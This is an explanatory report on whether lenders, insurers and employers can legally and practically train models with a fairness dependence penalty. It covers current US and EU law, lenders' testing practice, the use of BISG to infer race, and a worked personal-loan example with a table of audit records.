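There seems to be no documented case of a lender, insurer or employer using an HSIC penalty in a working system. Companies publish little about their methods, so some may use one privately. But the most detailed account of practice, *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), suggests that many US lenders would consider it too legally risky. The paper is based on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about how lenders test and adjust their models. The sample did not include smaller lenders or state regulators, and federal policy has changed since the interviews.

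### How lenders adjust their models now

Every interviewee at a lender covered by fair-lending law described a team responsible for compliance. These teams usually start by reviewing a model's inputs. Some keep red, yellow and green lists, where red inputs are banned, yellow ones need further analysis and green ones have a clear link to credit. The teams then test for disparate impact in the models that matter most to applicants, often using the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by another's.

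One lender instead compares each group's predicted default rate with its past default rate, and considers the model low-risk if it doesn't widen the historical gap between groups. This test is almost the opposite of parity because it accepts the recorded gap in default rates as the standard. It would therefore rarely give the lender a reason to use a dependence penalty.

If a model fails the test, many lenders look for a less discriminatory algorithm, one that performs about as well with a smaller disparity. Most interviewees said their main method was to remove one input at a time and retrain, which works poorly when several inputs carry the same information about the group. A few lenders build thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest one whose performance is within 1–2% of the best.

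One engineer in the study described using generative adversarial networks, in which two networks train against each other. This is the closest method to a dependence penalty in the study. The engineer found it far more effective than removing inputs, but the study gives no figures. Sharma also lists adversarial debiasing among the methods available for these searches, but says the paper does not describe what Upstart does. Neither source shows how many lenders or vendors use adversarial methods.

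Two features of current practice would hinder the use of an HSIC penalty. The first is that some lenders accept no loss of performance. One interviewee had heard modellers argue that a change of 0.000001 in a model's ranking accuracy was meaningful. Another pointed out that the same companies may let a model degrade by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it.

A lender that refuses any loss of accuracy rules out reductions in the gap between groups' mean predictions that would barely increase error. Suppose closing the gap completely would raise a model's squared error by 10%. The increase is proportional to the square of the fraction closed, so closing a tenth of the gap would raise the error by only 0.1%. A lender that accepted a 1% increase could close 32% of the gap, and one that accepted 2% could close 45%.

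The second obstacle is that many lenders keep demographic data away from the people who build their models. At one company, the builders could not see the results of the disparity test either, so they would learn that they had to change a model but not how to change it. Another lender gives its builders an automatic bias estimator but limits how often they can run it, because enough runs would indirectly reveal demographic information. Penalised training could conflict with such a limit because it is like running the estimator at every training step.

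For a linear model with linear kernels, the model builder doesn't need to see individuals' protected attributes. The only information about the attribute needed to fit the model is its covariance with each input, which the compliance team could calculate and pass on. A builder working with 50 inputs would receive 50 covariances rather than each person's race. However, this doesn't answer the legal objection, because the attribute still affects the weights.

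### Who has to test for disparities

The federal requirement on US lenders has weakened sharply. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination in all lending, and Regulation B, which implements it, had recognised disparate impact since 1977. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) reversed this in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which provides that the Act has no "effects test". According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the rule's effective date was 21 July 2026, but the bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement.

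Regular examinations by regulators could change practice considerably. Interviewees in Black and colleagues' study said that these examinations motivated their work much more than the risk of lawsuits did.

Whether ECOA covers disparate impact is disputed. Black and colleagues write that courts have consistently found that it does. The CFPB says that the Supreme Court has never examined the question and that the Act lacks the language about effects found in other discrimination laws. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, describes a challenge that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association filed on 29 October. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that it was the second such case. Neither case seems to have produced a ruling yet.

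Other laws still give many lenders a reason to test. The Fair Housing Act continues to recognise disparate impact in mortgage lending. Consumer Finance Monitor, in *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026), therefore expects the change to matter most for credit cards, car finance, personal loans and some business credit. State law can cover those products too. In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with a student lender over an AI underwriting model's effect on Black, Hispanic and noncitizen applicants, according to RiskTemplate's *Disparate Impact Testing for AI Lending Models* (2026), a compliance vendor's guide. Smith's *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (2026) reports that 14 state attorneys general said in September 2026 that they would keep enforcing civil rights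 protections in lending and employment.

Insurance has its own state rules. Colorado's SB21-169, passed in 2021, prohibits insurers from using outside consumer data or predictive models in ways that unfairly discriminate. Xin and colleagues describe the state's framework for testing models as a draft, so an insurer should check whether Colorado has since adopted it. New York's insurance regulator, in its 2024 Insurance Circular Letter No. 7, asks insurers to test for disproportionate effects and to look for a less discriminatory alternative if they find any. Such rules may be needed, since one interviewee in the lending study had seen no regular bias testing in insurance and thought insurers would do it only if the law required it.

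In hiring, the Supreme Court has recognised disparate impact since *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971, but federal enforcement relies mostly on individual complaints. A New Jersey rule adopted in December 2025 covers disparate impact in employment, housing and home lending. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) reports that state officials have said the rule's provisions on automated tools apply to lending. The association says in its lawsuit that businesses in housing and home lending must prove they had no less discriminatory way to reach their goal. If that is right, a lender that never looked for a less discriminatory alternative would have little evidence to offer in court.

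The EU AI Act classifies credit scoring, recruitment tools, and risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance as high-risk. Ceccon and colleagues note that the Act requires providers to look for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, but does not specify how much checking is enough. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the requirements for these uses until 2 December 2027.

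### Collecting or inferring the attribute

US mortgage lenders must collect applicants' race and ethnicity. Other lenders generally may not, except for purposes such as a self-test, in which a lender checks its own compliance. Under the CFPB's commentary, a creditor evaluating creditworthiness may not consider information that it is allowed to use only for a self-test. A developer who trains a credit model on self-test data could easily violate this rule, even if the finished model does not take race as an input.

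Inferring protected attributes is more common than asking people for them. Black and colleagues report that the CFPB reassured lenders, in a white paper on BISG, that they could use the method for testing. They argue that the acceptance of BISG has also given lenders a reason not to collect self-reported race. During the 2026 rulemaking, some commenters asked the bureau to confirm that lenders may lawfully use such techniques to check their compliance, but the amended text of Regulation B does not address this. According to Xin and colleagues, several emerging state frameworks for insurance explicitly allow for inferred attributes.

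Reliable probabilities require a sample of people whose protected attribute is known, which conflicts with the legal limits. In US consumer credit, a self-test is the most obvious source of such a sample, but it is also the most legally doubtful one to use in training.

EU law is stricter about collecting some attributes but clearer about using them to correct bias. Data protection law gives special protection to data on race, religion and health, but not to data on sex or age. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act let providers of high-risk systems process specially protected data if this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and synthetic or anonymised data was not enough. Providers had to restrict access to the data, not share it with other parties, and delete it once they had corrected the bias.

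The European Commission's original proposal for the Digital Omnibus would have extended this permission to other AI systems and to the companies that deploy them. A developer should check the amended Act for who may now rely on the permission and on what conditions. A developer that must delete the individual records also needs to plan for audits. Keeping the group totals and the covariances used in training would let an auditor check much of the arithmetic afterwards.

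### A search for a fairer model, or disparate treatment?

The CFPB's commentary is fairly clear that a statistically sound US credit-scoring system may use age in limited ways, but may not use any other protected attribute as a variable. This rules out the version of the penalised model that often works best, which keeps the attribute as an input. It also rules out some simpler approaches, such as including race as an input. *Selecting For Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), a research poster, reports that this reduced denial rates for Black borrowers.

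The dispute is about models that use the protected attribute only in training. The best argument for allowing them is that the finished model gives any two applicants with the same inputs the same prediction, whatever their race. Developers always choose among many possible models, and no applicant is entitled to the one with the largest gap between groups. On this view, the penalty is an efficient way to find a less discriminatory algorithm. Black and colleagues think lenders have read the ban on disparate treatment too broadly, and that a thorough legal review could clear many of the methods lenders avoid.

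The case against the penalty starts from the penalised model's implicit guess of the protected attribute. The developer has deliberately raised some people's scores and lowered others' according to how strongly their inputs suggest one group. The CFPB's commentary still prohibits neutral criteria that act as proxies if a creditor chooses or uses them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people because of a protected characteristic. An opponent could argue that the penalty fits this description. One reason the bureau gave for its rule was that disparate-impact liability might lead creditors to consider protected characteristics when developing policies.

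The Mortgage Bankers Association makes a related argument in a suit against New Jersey. Romero reports that it says the surest way to avoid liability under the state's rule is to make race-conscious choices, which federal law forbids. The suit concerns disparate-impact liability in general, not training penalties, and no judge had ruled on it by early September 2026.

No court seems to have decided whether a training penalty is disparate treatment. The closest Supreme Court case is probably *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because White candidates had done much better than Black candidates. The court ruled that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would otherwise have been liable for disparate impact. But it said that employers may consider, before giving a test,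 how to design it to be fair to people of every race. Supporters of the penalty can argue that training is part of design. Opponents can answer that designing a fair test is different from adjusting its scoring until the groups' averages match.

Since 1991, federal law has barred employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race or sex. A hiring model trained with the penalty doesn't change scores after producing them, but a court might still decide that the penalty has the same effect as adjusting them.

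Lenders seem more comfortable with a search than with a penalty. One engineer's legal and compliance colleagues approved a method that built many models and used their measured disparity to guide the search, because the protected attribute never entered the fitting directly. But in the earlier example with two proxies, a thorough enough search over weights would find the same model as the penalty, with weights of 0.5 and −0.5. If the developer's intention is what matters legally, it is the same for both methods.

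The objection is probably stronger when the penalty gives an irrelevant input new weight as a group marker than when it only reduces the model's reliance on proxies. A cautious developer could therefore prevent the penalty from increasing any flagged input's weight or reversing its sign. In the two-proxy example, this constraint would reduce accuracy as much as removing the second proxy does. No regulator has endorsed it as a safe harbour, but the lender could explain more simply what its model does.

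### One loan decision

Suppose an online company makes unsecured personal loans in several states, including Massachusetts. Group B makes up 10% of its applicants. The company approves people whose predicted chance of repayment is at least 80%, and its current model has a mean squared error of 0.100. (To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose its loan records represent all applicants and the ridge term is negligible.)

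The company first has to settle whether it can legally use the penalty. The Fair Housing Act does not cover these loans and Regulation B no longer recognises disparate impact, but state law might. The company's lawyers conclude in writing that it can defend a penalty used only in training. If they had concluded otherwise, the company could still have built candidate models without the protected attribute and compared their disparities afterwards.

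A lender that has no record of applicants' race can use probabilities from Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates race from surname and address, in the penalty. It can also ask a sample of applicants for their race as a self-test, and keep those answers out of training. This reduces the legal risk, but the penalty will miss any gap that doesn't show up in the BISG probabilities.

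The company's cut-off moves with its funding costs, which is an argument for full demographic parity. But the company chooses mean parity because it wants an exact solution, and decides to check approval rates separately. It doesn't know how much of the recorded gap in repayment is error, so it closes the gap only partly, accepting a 1% increase in squared error.

Group B's average prediction, measured with BISG, is 10 points lower, so the covariance between the predictions and the BISG probabilities is $0.1\times0.9\times(-0.10)=-0.009$. The inputs predict the probabilities moderately well, with $v=0.02$. Closing the gap completely would add $0.009^2/0.02\approx0.004$ to the squared error, an increase of 4%. Closing half the gap would add a quarter as much, or 1%, and takes $\eta=50$.

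The change to each person's prediction, in points, is

$$22.5\times(\text{probability of B suggested by the inputs}-0.10).$$

One applicant had a prediction of 78% and a 30% probability of belonging to B, estimated from their inputs. Their prediction rises by 4.5 points to 82.5%, and the company approves the loan. Another applicant had a prediction of 81% and an estimated 2% probability of belonging to B. Their prediction falls by 1.8 points to 79.2%, and the company refuses the loan, although this applicant might belong to B.

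In the self-test, the gap in average predictions among 10,000 applicants who stated their race is 6 points, slightly more than the BISG estimate. The approval rate is 58% for B and 72% for everyone else, a gap of 14 points with a 95% interval from 11 to 17.

The refused applicant, who would have got a loan from the ordinary model, could allege disparate treatment by the company. Applicants from group B could point to the 14-point gap and allege disparate impact under state law. The company must also give the refused applicant the main reasons for its decision. If the penalty had reversed the weight on income, the company might have to tell the applicant that their income was too high in order to give an accurate notice.

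Lenders often write a memo for regulators that lists a model's inputs, performance and test results, along with any fairer alternatives and the reasons for rejecting them. For a penalised model, an auditor would need more:

| Choice | Records to keep |
|---|---|
| Using the attribute in training | The legal advice, its date, the states it covers, and a log of who had access to the data |
| Inputs | The review list with a reason for each input, and a joint test of how well the inputs predict the group |
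| Outcome | How the company defined repayment, and any evidence that the recorded gap is partly error |
| Attribute | The BISG version and census tables, the self-test's questions and response rate, and proof that training did not use the answers |
| Penalty | The kernels, group coding, η, ridge parameter, code and list of training records |
| Alternatives | The accuracy and gap of every candidate, including the model without a penalty, and why the company rejected it |
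| Results | Gaps in predictions and approvals, with intervals, at several cut-offs |
| Each application | The prediction with and without the penalty, the reasons given to the applicant, and any staff override |
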